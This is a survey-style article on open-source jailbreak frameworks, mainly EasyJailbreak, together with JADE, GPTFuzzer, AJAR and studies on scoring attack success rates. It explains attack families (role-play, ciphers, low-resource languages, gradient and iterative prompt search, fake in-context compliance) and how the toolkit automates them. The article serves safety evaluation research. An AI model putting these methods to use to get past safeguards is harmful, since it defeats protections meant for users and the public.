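# EasyJailbreak and other open-source jailbreak frameworks from Chinese research groups

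## Jailbreaks and the case for a common toolkit

A jailbreak framework is a software library that gathers published attacks on language models' safeguards behind one interface, so that researchers can run and score them in the same way. A group at Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory released EasyJailbreak, an early Chinese example, in March 2024. It is intended for people who test model safety, but anyone who wants to defeat a model's safeguards can use the same code.

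### Safety training and its gaps

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous body of internet text, and they cannot remove all the harmful material from it. At this stage the model tends to produce unsafe content. *JADE* (Zhang, Pan and Yang, 2023) describes the two usual remedies. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on answers that people have written to unsafe instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a second model on examples of good and bad answers, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Many commercial services also filter what users send and what the model returns. These measures work fairly well against plain questions. In late 2023, *JADE* put the usual rate of unsafe answers on existing safety tests below 20%.

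A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safety training or filters should prevent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines it as a direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". The user carries out a direct attack, whereas in an indirect attack a third party plants instructions in a web page or an e-mail that the model later reads.

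Jailbreaks work because safety training covers only some of the ways a person can phrase a request. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, in which a model stops refusing when the wording changes but the harmful intent does not. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes from earlier work that more capable models are not reliably more resistant. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on attacks that open up a model for long harmful tasks, Davies reports that every system tested could still be broken, although the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. He attributes this increase to engineering effort by the developers.

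Attackers also differ in what they can see. A white-box attack uses the model's weights or gradients, so it requires a model whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 2. Gradients measure how a small change in the input would shift the output, and the attacker uses them to choose which piece of text to swap next. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, which are all an ordinary GPT-4 customer can see. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "white-box" for attackers with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and call everything between the two extremes "gray-box". They also describe how an attacker without access to a closed model's weights can craft an input on an open model and then try it on the closed one.

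### How researchers score an attack

A test starts with a query, the forbidden request that the tester wants answered. The attack rewrites the query or wraps it in other text, and sends the result to the target model (some papers call it the "victim model"). A judge then decides whether the response counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a list of telltale phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. Testers often take their queries from AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions released in 2023 together with GCG, a well-known white-box attack.

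The headline number is the attack success rate, or ASR. Ran, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakEval*, a study and toolkit from Tsinghua University, write an attack as a function A that takes a target model M and a query x and returns a response. An ideal judge would give 1 if the response fulfils the forbidden intent of the query in a harmful way, and 0 otherwise. Researchers have no ideal judge, so they use an approximation, E. Over a list of queries D, the success rate is then:

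ASR = (1 / |D|) × Σ E(x, A(M, x)), summed over every x in D

If D holds 100 queries and the judge scores 40 of the responses as 1, the ASR is 40%. A different list of queries, another target model or a stricter judge can change this result even if the attack A stays the same. The settings inside A also matter, such as how many attempts it may make on each query.

### Three families of attack

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *EasyJailbreak*, the paper that introduced the framework, sort attacks into three families.

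In human design, a person writes the prompt by hand, often by giving the model a role to play or setting the request inside a fictional scene. These attacks are quick to run, but Zhou and colleagues warn that they may succeed much less often when developers update or replace a model.

Long-tail encoding rewrites a query in a form that was rare in safety training but that the model can still process because its pretraining was so broad. The form may be a language with little text online, a cipher or program code.

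In prompt optimization, a program repeatedly alters candidate prompts and keeps the promising ones. GCG does this with gradients, AutoDAN uses techniques from genetic algorithms, and PAIR has a language model revise the prompt based on earlier scores. Many of EasyJailbreak's parts come from GPTFuzzer, another prompt optimization method. The search is slow. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, prompt optimization attacks took 764 hours on the smaller of two Llama 2 models and 804 hours on the larger.

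The families are not sharply separated. Zhou and colleagues class an attack called JailBroken as human design, but half of its twelve rules for altering a query are plain encodings such as Base64 and Rot13, and these seem to belong in the long-tail group. The average for a whole family therefore depends partly on how they classified each attack. All three families also work on the text of the prompt. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* mentions attacks that change the settings by which a model picks its next word, and these have no obvious place in the scheme.

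### Ninety papers and no common yardstick

Ran and colleagues reviewed nearly ninety papers on jailbreaks that appeared between May 2023 and April 2024. Each team tended to use its own queries, target models and judge. Some published no code, so anyone who wanted to test against their attack had to rebuild it from the description.

Zhou and colleagues find it "difficult to compare these attacks directly and fairly", since researchers often evaluate them on different data and different target models. They add that reimplementing earlier work is slow and error-prone when the source code is missing. They conclude that the lack of a standard implementation framework limits comprehensive testing of model security and makes weaknesses harder to find and fix.

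Testing an attack on only one model can make it look devastating or nearly useless, depending on the model. In the results that Zhou and colleagues later obtained with their own framework, an attack that translates queries into less common languages succeeded on 100% of queries against GPT-3.5-Turbo but only 2% against the smaller Llama 2 model.

The judge causes a similar problem. Ran and colleagues found four broad types in use and no consensus on which to prefer. Teams that used the same type still differed on the details. One method that takes little compute counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of a set of refusal phrases. Ran and colleagues list five such sets from five papers, the shortest with 7 phrases and the longest with 28. If a model refuses in words found only in the longest set, the attack would count as successful under the shortest.

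According to Ran and colleagues, phrase matching stayed popular partly because well-known early attacks had used it and later researchers wanted to compare their results with the earlier ones. This kept results comparable, but it meant continuing to use a weak judge. A better solution is a shared harness, which is code that runs every attack with the same data, settings and judge, so that anyone who improves the judge can rerun all the attacks. EasyJailbreak was one attempt at this, as were HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two benchmarks from the same months.

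### JADE, an earlier tool from Fudan

Fudan University already had a tool, JADE, that automatically altered questions until a model's safeguards failed. The university's System Software and Security Lab published it in November 2023, and Zhang and colleagues call it a linguistic fuzzing platform. Fuzzing is a software testing method in which engineers feed a program altered inputs until something breaks.

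JADE starts from a seed question with harmful intent and parses its grammar into a tree. It then applies rules, based on Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar, that add phrases to the tree, move phrases, or replace words with less common synonyms. Native speakers wrote separate rules for Chinese and English. The question grows more complicated while its core meaning stays roughly the same, and JADE sends each version to the target models until one of them answers.

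Zhang and colleagues tested eight open Chinese models, six commercial Chinese models and four that they class as commercial English models. The altered questions drew unsafe answers more than 70% of the time on average in each group, compared with about 20% or 10% for the seed questions (the paper gives both figures). Human annotators made the final decision on whether an answer was unsafe, a check that many papers of the time lacked.

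The 70% figure covers only questions that had already worked on at least one model. The team ran JADE against one model in each group, collected the questions that broke it, and then tried those questions on the other models. The result is good evidence that the models share a weakness, but a poor guide to how often JADE would succeed on a fresh list of queries.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish their method from jailbreaking, on the ground that jailbreak templates add a lot of irrelevant or garbled text while JADE's questions remain natural sentences. Under the definition from the US standards institute the difference hardly matters, since both aim to get past a refusal. The more practical difference lies in what the two Fudan teams released. JADE's authors put sample questions online and asked readers who wanted more to contact them. EasyJailbreak's authors published the machinery. (The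 word "seed" also changes its meaning between the two: in JADE it is the harmful question, in EasyJailbreak a prompt template into which the user inserts the question.)

### What the EasyJailbreak team released

The EasyJailbreak paper has 21 authors, none of whom worked on JADE. They come from Fudan's School of Computer Science and Institute of Modern Languages and Linguistics, and from Shanghai AI Laboratory. All the contact addresses are at Fudan.

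The EasyJailbreak (2024) team opened its code repository on 31 January 2024, according to the project's GitHub record, some weeks before the paper came out. With the paper, the team released documentation, result files, a Python package that users can install with a single command, and a website where visitors can look up results and view example jailbreaks. The package contains twelve "recipes", the team's term for published attacks that it rebuilt from the framework's own components. The result files cover eleven of them on ten models and omit the twelfth, a tree-search attack called TAP. This probably explains why the paper lists the number of supported attacks as eleven in one place and twelve in another.

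The code is released under the GNU General Public License, version 3. Anyone may run, change and share it, but anyone who distributes a modified version must use the same licence. The licence does not restrict what people use the code for.

### Two claims to test

Zhou and colleagues list "Standardized Benchmarking" first among their framework's advantages, and write that researchers can now compare these attacks within a unified framework for the first time. The larger claim, that toolkits of this kind standardized evaluation across the field, requires much more than a working library. The twelve rebuilt attacks have to perform like the originals, or the results don't show how the originals compare. Other teams also have to use the same data and the same judge, or EasyJailbreak has standardized only its own results.

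The other claim is that these toolkits made attacks easier. EasyJailbreak's developers partly support this claim themselves by advertising that the modular design "lowers the development barrier for new attacks" and that a user can run an existing attack with a few lines of code. The title on the project's website, *An easy-to-use Python framework to generate adversarial jailbreak prompts*, also presents the software as a generator of attacks. The paper's ethics statement acknowledges the "dual-use potential" and asks for responsible use, but the licence gives the developers no means to enforce this.

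The package clearly saves work for someone who wants to run a known attack on an open model from 2023. It may not help anyone get dangerous material out of a well-defended commercial system, since the attacks were already public when the team collected them and developers could read the same papers.

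## How EasyJailbreak divides an attack into components

Zhou and colleagues designed EasyJailbreak on the assumption that most published attacks follow the same few steps. An attack selects a prompt, alters it, discards altered versions that seem unlikely to work, and checks whether any of the rest drew an answer from the target model. Each step has its own component, called the selector, the mutator, the constraint and the evaluator (their name for the judge). In principle, a researcher can then rebuild an old attack or assemble a new one by combining existing components.

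### One cycle, from preparation to report

Before a run, the user supplies queries, seeds and models. The queries can come from AdvBench or the user's own file. Each seed is a prompt template with a gap for the query. An attack may use up to three models: the target model, an attack model that writes or rewrites prompts, and an evaluation model that judges the responses. One model can fill more than one role. In the paper's example, GPT-4 both writes the prompts and judges the responses, while the open model Vicuna is the target.

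The software then runs a loop, which the developers describe in the project's README (the catalogue Ecosyste.ms keeps a copy). Suppose the selector picks one template from a pool of 50, and the mutator turns it into four variants. The constraint discards one variant that has drifted off the query's subject. The software inserts the query into the other three and sends them to the target model, and the judge scores the responses. The selector takes those scores into account when it picks the next template.

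This feedback is what makes the procedure a search. Without it, the program would just work through a list of prompts.

Each recipe has its own stopping rule. According to the *Attacker Module* page of EasyJailbreak's documentation, the GPTFuzzer recipe stops by default after 100 queries to the target model, 100 successes, 100 refusals or 100 rounds, whichever comes first. The GCG recipe has a single limit of 500 rounds. When the loop ends, the user gets a report with the success rate, the perplexity of the responses (a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text) and a record of the prompts, responses and verdicts for every query.

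### What can fill each slot

A selector chooses which candidate prompts to develop further. It matters most when the mutators multiply prompts quickly. If every prompt yields four variants, a single prompt has 4,096 descendants after six rounds, and sending them all to GPT-4 would be expensive.

EasyJailbreak's *Selector Module* documents seven selectors:

- *Random* draws any candidate from the pool.
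- *Round-robin* takes the candidates in turn.
- *UCB* (upper confidence bound) weighs a candidate's past success against how rarely the attack has tried it.
- *EXP3* gives each candidate a weight, raises the weight after a success, and draws at random with the odds tilted towards heavier candidates.
- *MCTS-Explore* arranges the candidates in a family tree and searches down its branches.
- *SelectBasedOnScores* keeps the candidates with the highest scores, under a scoring method that the user supplies.
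- *ReferenceLossSelector* starts from a reference answer that the attacker would like to see, and keeps the prompts that make this answer most likely. It requires white-box access.

The random and round-robin selectors ignore the judge's scores, so an attack that uses them has no feedback at this point in the loop.

A mutator changes a prompt, and Zhou and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Rule-based mutators apply a fixed procedure, such as Base64 encoding or a Caesar cipher. Generation mutators use a language model to rephrase or translate the prompt. Gradient-based mutators, such as GCG's, make small replacements that raise the likelihood of the reference answer. The paper gives translation as an example of a generation mutator, but the sample code in the README imports the translation mutator from the rule-based folder.

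A constraint discards candidates that are not worth sending to the target model. EasyJailbreak has three. *DeleteHarmLess* removes prompts that a language model classifies as harmless, which happens when a mutator has rewritten a query so heavily that nothing forbidden remains. *DeleteOffTopic* removes prompts that no longer concern the original query. *PerplexityConstraint* removes text to which a language model assigns very low probability, such as a string of garbled characters. The first two require calls to a language model, so they are useful mainly when access to the target is slow, expensive or limited.

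EasyJailbreak's *Evaluator Module* judges responses using rules, trained classifiers or general-purpose language models. Among the rule-based judges, *Match* requires the whole response to equal a reference answer, and *PrefixExactMatch* requires only the same opening. *PatternJudge* searches the response for particular phrases. According to the documentation, it counts a response as a success unless it finds a failure phrase, which is the refusal-phrase method that Ran and colleagues found in many papers. Zhou and colleagues instead describe the pattern as something a successful response must contain. The classifier and language-model judges each come in two versions, one that returns a yes or no and one that returns a grade from 0 to 9.

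Judges differ widely in accuracy. In this design, an inaccurate judge harms both the attack, because its scores guide the search and can end it early, and the measured success rate, which is calculated from its verdicts. For their published results, Zhou and colleagues ran each recipe with its own judge and then rescored all the outcomes with GPT-4-Turbo. This makes the final scoring uniform, but it cannot correct a search that stopped too soon because a lenient judge scored a useless answer as a success.

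### The debt to GPTFuzzer

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) had already built an attack around this kind of loop in *GPTFUZZER*. The team, from Northwestern University and the Chinese company Ant Group, modelled it on AFL, a popular software fuzzer. AFL keeps a pool of inputs, picks one, alters it and runs the program being tested on the result. If the program crashes, or takes a path through its code that no earlier input took, AFL adds the new input to the pool.

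To apply this to language models, Yu and colleagues had to replace most of the parts. Their pool began with 77 jailbreak templates that people had written and posted online. AFL alters inputs by scrambling data, which would turn English into nonsense, so they had ChatGPT alter the templates instead. It had five operations: write a new template in the same style, combine two templates, or expand, shorten or rephrase one.

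Yu and colleagues also needed a substitute for the crash that reveals a bug in software fuzzing, since a language model doesn't crash when it gives a forbidden answer. They combined the 77 templates with 100 questions, collected ChatGPT's 7,700 responses and labelled them all by hand. They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to predict the labels. GPTFuzzer adds a new template to the pool only if this judgment model classifies at least one of the resulting responses as a successful jailbreak.

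AFL keeps an input that opens a new path through the target program even if nothing crashes, because the new path is a sign of partial progress. GPTFuzzer gets no such signal from its target. When it attacks a single question, it discards a template that almost worked along with those that failed completely. The 0-to-9 grades in EasyJailbreak's versions of PAIR and TAP are closer to AFL's signal, provided that a language model can tell a near miss from a plain refusal.

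EasyJailbreak takes many of its components from GPTFuzzer. Zhou and colleagues credit four of their seven selectors to GPTFuzzer, which also has a random selector. They also reused its trained classifier and the instructions they gave GPT-4-Turbo for the final scoring. The score-based selector and *DeleteOffTopic* come from TAP, and *DeleteHarmLess* comes from ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites a query and nests it in an innocent-looking task. Many of the mutators, such as the ciphers and encodings, also come from other attacks. EasyJailbreak's recipe for GPTFuzzer includes a translation operator that is not among the original five.

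### A worked example of selection

The UCB selector shows how feedback changes what an attack tries next. Yu and colleagues give each seed the score

score = r̄ + c × √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

and pick the seed with the highest score. Here r̄ is the seed's average reward so far, n is the number of times the selector has chosen it, and N is the total number of rounds. The first term favours seeds that have worked. The other term favours seeds that the attack has hardly tried, and the constant c sets how much this counts.

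Take three seeds after 20 rounds, with invented tallies:

| Seed | Times chosen (n) | Average reward (r̄) | Square-root term | Score with c = 1 | Score with c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.18 | 0.64 |
| B | 7 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 1.27 | 0.57 |
| C | 1 | 0.00 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 0.35 |

With c = 1, EasyJailbreak's default, the selector picks C. C failed on its only attempt, but one failure is weak evidence. If C fails twice more, its score falls to 1.24 and the selector switches to B, which by then scores 1.28. With c = 0.2, the selector would have stayed with A, the seed with the best record.

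Yu and colleagues worried that UCB might settle on one early success and its offspring and neglect the rest of the pool. Their remedy was MCTS-Explore, which starts at the root of the family tree and repeatedly moves to the child with the best UCB-style score. At each step it may also stop early, with a fixed probability, so that older templates get another chance. It also reduces the reward for long lines of descent:

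reward = max(reward − α × path length, β)

With EasyJailbreak's default values, α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, a reward of 0.6 falls to 0.3 on a path of three templates. On a path of five, it would fall to 0.1, but the floor keeps it at 0.2.

The choice of selector made a large difference in their tests on the smaller Llama 2 model. With round-robin selection, the best single template that GPTFuzzer found worked on 29% of the questions. The figure was 37% with random selection, 55% with UCB and 60% with MCTS-Explore. This is good evidence for treating selection as a separate component, at least for an attack that maintains a large pool of templates.

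### Twelve recipes in four slots

Most attacks in EasyJailbreak do not maintain such a pool. The table below, based on the README, gives the number of mutators in each recipe. A dash marks an empty slot.

| Recipe | Selector | Mutators | Constraint | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Highest scores | 1 | Off-topic | Language model, graded |
| GPTFuzzer | Five to choose from | 6 | – | Classifier |
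| GCG | Reference loss | 1 | – | Opening of response |
| ReNeLLM | – | 6 | Harmless | Language model |
| AutoDAN | – | 3 | – | Phrases |
| PAIR | – | 1 | – | Language model, graded |
| JailBroken | – | 12 | – | Language model |
| Cipher | – | 4 | – | Language model |
| CodeChameleon | – | 4 | – | Language model, graded |
| DeepInception | – | 1 | – | Language model |
| MultiLingual | – | 1 | – | Language model |
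| ICA | – | – | – | Phrases |

Of the twelve recipes, only TAP has all four components, and eight have neither a selector nor a constraint. However, the corresponding table by Zhou and colleagues lists a random selector for ReNeLLM, which would make it the second recipe with all four.

TAP fits the scheme almost perfectly. It grows a tree of prompts in four phases, which the *Attacker Module* lists as branching, pruning, querying and a second pruning. With the default settings, an attack model can write four variants of each of ten prompts. The constraint removes off-topic variants, the target model answers the rest, the judge grades the answers, and the selector keeps the ten best prompts for the next round.

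In-Context Attack (ICA) is at the other end of the range. It places made-up examples of a model complying with harmful requests before the real query, in the hope that the target model will continue the pattern. The attack consists entirely of those examples, so the four components describe only how to score it.

A recipe can leave a slot empty because it doesn't need that component. Cipher and MultiLingual, for example, rewrite a query in fixed ways and send off the results, so they have nothing to select. At least five of the recipes, including these two, can accurately be described as searches that end after one round, though that description is not very informative.

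AutoDAN is a harder case because its selector slot in the table is empty even though it does select prompts. It is a genetic algorithm that breeds prompts over many generations and favours the fittest as parents. The documentation lists a "roulette wheel" routine for choosing parents and a setting for the share of elite prompts, but both belong to the AutoDAN recipe's own code. Anyone who wanted to use AutoDAN's selection method in another attack could not simply pick it from the list of selectors.

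In the documentation, every recipe has its own class (a self-contained unit of code) with its own attack routine. The loop in the paper's diagram is therefore more a plan that the recipes follow to varying degrees than shared code that runs them all. The recipes reliably share one format for queries and results, one way of connecting models, and a common set of mutators and judges, which is less ambitious than a shared loop but probably more useful.

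### PAIR and the missing memory

PAIR does not fit well either. In PAIR, an attack model writes a prompt, receives the target's response and the judge's grade, and tries again. By default, EasyJailbreak runs five streams of this process for five rounds each and keeps the last three exchanges in context. The README lists the whole process as a single mutator, *HistoricalInsight*.

An ordinary mutator such as Base64 changes a prompt the same way no matter what happened before, whereas the output of *HistoricalInsight* depends on earlier prompts, responses and grades. In the general loop the judge's score goes to the selector, but PAIR has no selector, so the score has to go to the attack model, which uses it to identify what was wrong with the last attempt, choose whether to keep the approach and word the next version. Calling all this "mutation" makes PAIR look as simple as a cipher in the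 table, although it includes most of the steps of a search.

Nearly every attack would fit the scheme if a mutator were defined as anything that produces a new prompt from whatever information is available, but researchers could no longer use the definition to tell which parts are interchangeable. A researcher can swap Base64 for Rot13 without changing the rest of an attack, whereas replacing *HistoricalInsight* with Base64 in PAIR would produce a different attack.

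The four-part scheme also has a precedent in TextAttack, a toolkit from the older field of attacks on text classifiers and similar models. TextAttack combines transformations, constraints and a search method, and its ready-made attacks are also called "recipes". Its constraints check that an altered sentence is still grammatical and close to the original in meaning, because replacing a film review with a different one wouldn't reveal a flaw in the classifier. A jailbreak can be gibberish as long as it works, so EasyJailbreak needs constraints mostly to save effort, which may be why so few of its recipes have any.

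Later toolkits standardize attacks differently. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) goes further than EasyJailbreak by treating more than 45 attacks, including some on image classifiers, as iterative optimization problems over different kinds of input. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) imposes less structure. Each attack is a module that must accept and return data in a fixed form and declare its settings, but its internal logic can be specific to the paper it comes from. EasyJailbreak's recipes work in roughly the same way in practice.

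### Conversations and agents

All of these recipes date from a period when most attacks consisted of a single message. Yu and colleagues converted the multi-turn templates in their collection into single-turn ones so that each attempt would use exactly one query. The loop depends on this simplification because it lets the program try another prompt after a failure without the failed attempt remaining in the target model's context.

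In a multi-turn attack, the target model has the earlier turns in its context. Crescendo, for example, begins with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden one over several turns. If the model refuses halfway, the refusal stays in the conversation and tends to make further refusals more likely. The attacker then has to decide whether to continue, change the subject, or delete the last exchange and resume from an earlier point.

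Dou and Yang (2026) argue in *AJAR* that existing frameworks handle such decisions badly. They acknowledge that EasyJailbreak made attacks more modular, but object that the control flow in such systems (the order in which an attack takes its steps) remains "mostly fixed in code". They make the same complaint about Microsoft's PyRIT and about OpenRT, a newer framework that divides attacks differently.

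In AJAR, a framework from Southeast University in Nanjing, a language model called the Auditor controls the attack. Each attack becomes a set of services that the Auditor can call, for instance to plan, write the next question or score a response. The Auditor selects which service to call and whether to roll the conversation back. AJAR therefore standardizes only the interface between an attack and its controller, and does not require every attack to follow the same loop.

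Dou and Yang tested this on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, with a small Llama 3.1 model as the target. X-Teaming, an attack that uses several cooperating models, succeeded on 65% of the requests in its original version and 76% under AJAR. AJAR succeeded on 47 requests where the original failed, and failed on 25 where the original succeeded. In 36 of the 47, the Auditor had rolled back the conversation at least once before the success. This fits their explanation, but the rollback need not have caused the success, and the Auditor changes other things about the attack too. For Crescendo, they compared AJAR with PyRIT's version. AJAR succeeded on 91% of the requests and PyRIT on 87.5%. Only AJAR succeeded on 22 requests and only PyRIT on 15, a difference that could easily be chance.

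Dou and Yang did not run EasyJailbreak, so their experiment does not measure how much its fixed control flow limits it. A programmer could work around the limitation by treating a whole conversation as a candidate and writing a selector that returns to an earlier branch, much as TAP does with single prompts. But this would require a new recipe with a new loop, which is more or less Dou and Yang's complaint.

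EasyJailbreak's judges read the text of a response, so they can also miss harm done by an agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent can make a harmful tool call while its text remains polite. AJAR gives the target model simulated tools and intercepts the calls, so that a tester can see a dangerous action without letting it happen. Adding tools raised the success rate of ActorAttack, which builds its questions around a cast of characters, from 51% to 56%, but lowered Crescendo's from 91% to 78% and X-Teaming's from 76% to 55.5%. Dou and Yang suggest that tool calls interrupt the gradual build-up that Crescendo and X-Teaming rely on. If so, a tester can't add tools as another component and expect the others to work as before.

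### Do recombined parts make stronger attacks?

The modular design lets users combine parts from different attacks. Zhou and colleagues published results only for existing attacks rebuilt in the framework, and did not test whether new combinations work better than the originals.

Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, directly tested one type of recombination. They wrote their own versions of twelve simple techniques and applied each one alone to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. They then applied every ordered pair of two different techniques, 132 in total. The targets were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model. A response counted as a success only if one classifier labeled it unsafe and another labeled it as fulfilling the original request.

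Most of the techniques were weak on their own. The average success rate was 14.8% on GPT-3.5-Turbo, 11.9% on the DeepSeek model and 7.0% on GPT-4-Turbo, and one unusually strong technique accounted for much of each average.

Both changes had to remain recognizable in the final prompt, and the chain had to succeed more often than either technique alone. Many chains did not meet the first requirement. When the first technique altered the characters or format of the text, the second often erased the change or could not work with the altered text. Bugnot and colleagues excluded the half of the pairs in which both changes survived least often and compared success rates for the rest.

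Between 5% and 14% of the pairs did better than either of their techniques alone, depending on the target model. No pair did so on all three models. Chains that included the strongest technique generally did worse than that technique by itself.

Even these low figures may be too high. Bugnot and colleagues calculated each chain's success rate only on the requests where both changes had survived, but calculated each single technique's rate on all 520, so the rates cover different sets of requests. They also counted any improvement, however small. With many pairs to compare and many baselines close to zero, a few pairs would probably show an improvement by chance.

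A determined attacker might do better. The chains had only two steps, in a fixed order, and the process didn't use failed attempts to improve later ones, so Bugnot and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound. The models were also old by 2026. The team picked them because they block direct requests but don't stop every weak attack.

Yu and colleagues had earlier found that mixing operations helped. With all five operations available, GPTFuzzer's best template worked on 60% of the questions against the smaller Llama 2 model. With only one, it worked on 23% to 47%, depending on which one. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because GPTFuzzer can try thousands of combinations and discards those that fail, whereas Bugnot and colleagues applied each pair blindly and counted all the results. Mixing parts may therefore help mainly when an attack can also discard bad mixtures, and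 eight of EasyJailbreak's twelve recipes have nothing in the two slots meant for discarding them.

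## What an attack success rate measures

Most claims about jailbreak frameworks rest on the attack success rate (ASR), the share of queries on which a judge scores the attack as successful. This rate depends on much more than the attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* treats ASR as a function of the query set, the target model, the judge and the protocol. The protocol includes the number of attempts allowed per query, the target model's decoding settings and when the attack stops.

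### Four choices behind one number

*Jailbreak Foundry* uses two published attack success rates to illustrate the problem. QueryAttack, which writes a request as a database query, had a reported rate of 82.2% against GPT-4 on AdvBench. Past-Tense, which rephrases a request as a question about the past, had a reported rate of 88.0% against GPT-4o on the queries from JailbreakBench. Both evaluations used GPT-4 as the judge, but the target models, queries and protocols differed, so the two rates don't show which attack is stronger.

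*Comparison requires valid measurement*, a 2026 Microsoft paper by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, compares this to a medical study that reports three-year survival for one treatment and two-year survival for another. Both figures can be accurate, but the comparison is still meaningless. The paper sets two conditions for comparing ASRs, neither of which a larger sample helps to meet: the quantities that the two tests try to estimate must be worth comparing, and each ASR must be a valid measurement of its quantity.

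The choice of queries matters because models answer some "forbidden" queries without any jailbreak. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from two Hong Kong universities, reports that the open model Mixtral fails to refuse about 40% of the requests in AdvBench, so an attack that left the requests unchanged could score about 40%. Other queries ask for something harmless apart from the word "illegal", so even a good answer does little damage.

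The model's name doesn't fully describe the target either. Operators usually place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message. Two teams that use different system prompts are testing somewhat different targets, even if both call the model Llama 2.

The number of attempts has an especially large effect. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, allowing 20 attempts instead of one raises the ASR from 5% to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. How much an attacker gains by repeating a prompt depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this with 100 harmful prompts. As they raised the temperature, the average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat, except at the highest settings, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied. A prompt tends to work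 always or never at low temperature, but more prompts work some of the time at higher temperatures, so repeating them is more likely to produce at least one success.

### Not refusing and being useful

A response can avoid refusing and still be useless. Huang and colleagues list several ways this happens. A model may agree and then decline in the next sentence, offer only general advice, reword the request, produce garbled text or answer a different question. A judge that looks only for refusal phrases will count many of these responses as successes.

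*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* uses 330 responses that eight attacks drew from GPT-4o mini, none of them outright refusals. Human labellers counted only 73 of these (22%) as successful jailbreaks, while a judge that treated every non-refusal as a success would have given a success rate of 100%.

Researchers disagree about whether a response has to be useful to count as a successful attack. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) grades responses from 1 to 5 and counts a 4 as a success. A response that tries to comply but is vague, incorrect or of no practical use can get a 4. StrongREJECT, a benchmark with its own judge, gives refusals a score of zero and rates other responses on how convincing and specific they are.

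Both definitions are reasonable. Measuring willingness to comply shows whether safety training held, which matters even if the model complies incompetently, because its successor may be more competent. Measuring usefulness gives a better idea of the harm someone could do with the output. The same attack could have an ASR of 60% under the first definition and 15% under the second, so the number means little unless the researchers say which they used.

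### EasyJailbreak's comparison of five judges

Zhou and colleagues tested five judges on 400 human-labelled responses. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts as successes.

| Judge | Accuracy | TPR | FPR | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule matching | 66.75% | 73.98% | 40.20% | 1 second |
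| GPTFuzzer's classifier | 90.50% | 84.49% | 3.92% | 15 seconds |
| Llama Guard 7B | 79.75% | 64.29% | 5.39% | 3.5 minutes |
| ChatGPT | 85.50% | 85.71% | 14.71% | 3 minutes |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.50% | 94.38% | 7.35% | 12 minutes |

Rule matching counts two in five failed attacks as successes. It also misses about a quarter of the real successes, perhaps because a full answer to a harmful question can contain a word like "illegal" or "cannot". The false positives seem to occur because no list of phrases can cover all the ways a model fails to help. Zhou and colleagues blame them partly on the method's "strictness", but a strict judge should produce fewer of them.

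GPT-4-turbo is the most accurate judge, and EasyJailbreak uses it to score its main results. However, GPTFuzzer's small classifier has about half GPT-4-turbo's false positive rate and runs 48 times as fast.

The accuracy figures also depend on the mix of successes and failures among the responses. The published rates are consistent with a set of about 196 successes and 204 failures. Against a well-defended model, nearly all responses will be failures, so the false positive rate matters much more.

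### A worked example

The measured rate combines the successes that the judge recognizes with the failures that it mistakes for successes:

measured rate = true rate × TPR + (1 − true rate) × FPR

Suppose an attack succeeds on 10 of 100 queries. Rule matching would recognize about 7 of the 10 successes and mislabel about 36 of the 90 failures as successes, for a measured ASR of 44%. GPT-4-turbo, the most accurate judge in the comparison, would recognize about 9 successes and mislabel 7 failures, for a measured ASR of 16%, which still overstates the attack's success rate by more than half.

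The same calculation for other true rates gives:

| Judge | True ASR 0% | True ASR 10% | True ASR 50% | True ASR 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule matching | 40% | 44% | 57% | 71% |
| GPTFuzzer's classifier | 4% | 12% | 44% | 76% |
| Llama Guard 7B | 5% | 11% | 35% | 58% |
| ChatGPT | 15% | 22% | 50% | 79% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 7% | 16% | 51% | 86% |

With these error rates, the expected success rate under rule matching always falls between 40% and 74%. An attack that never works has an expected score of 40%, and a 40-point difference between two attacks shrinks to about 14 points.

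When the true attack success rate is 10%, Llama Guard's estimate is the closest, but only because the successes it misses nearly cancel out the failures it counts as successes. When the true rate is 90%, there are few failures to miscount, and its estimate is 32 percentage points too low. A judge can therefore overestimate the success rate of weak attacks and underestimate that of strong ones.

### Correcting a measured rate, and when this fails

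Anyone who knows a judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For a measured rate of 16% under GPT-4-turbo, this formula gives (0.16 − 0.0735) / (0.9438 − 0.0735), or about 10%. It is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with the error rates estimated from a calibration set of human-labelled responses.

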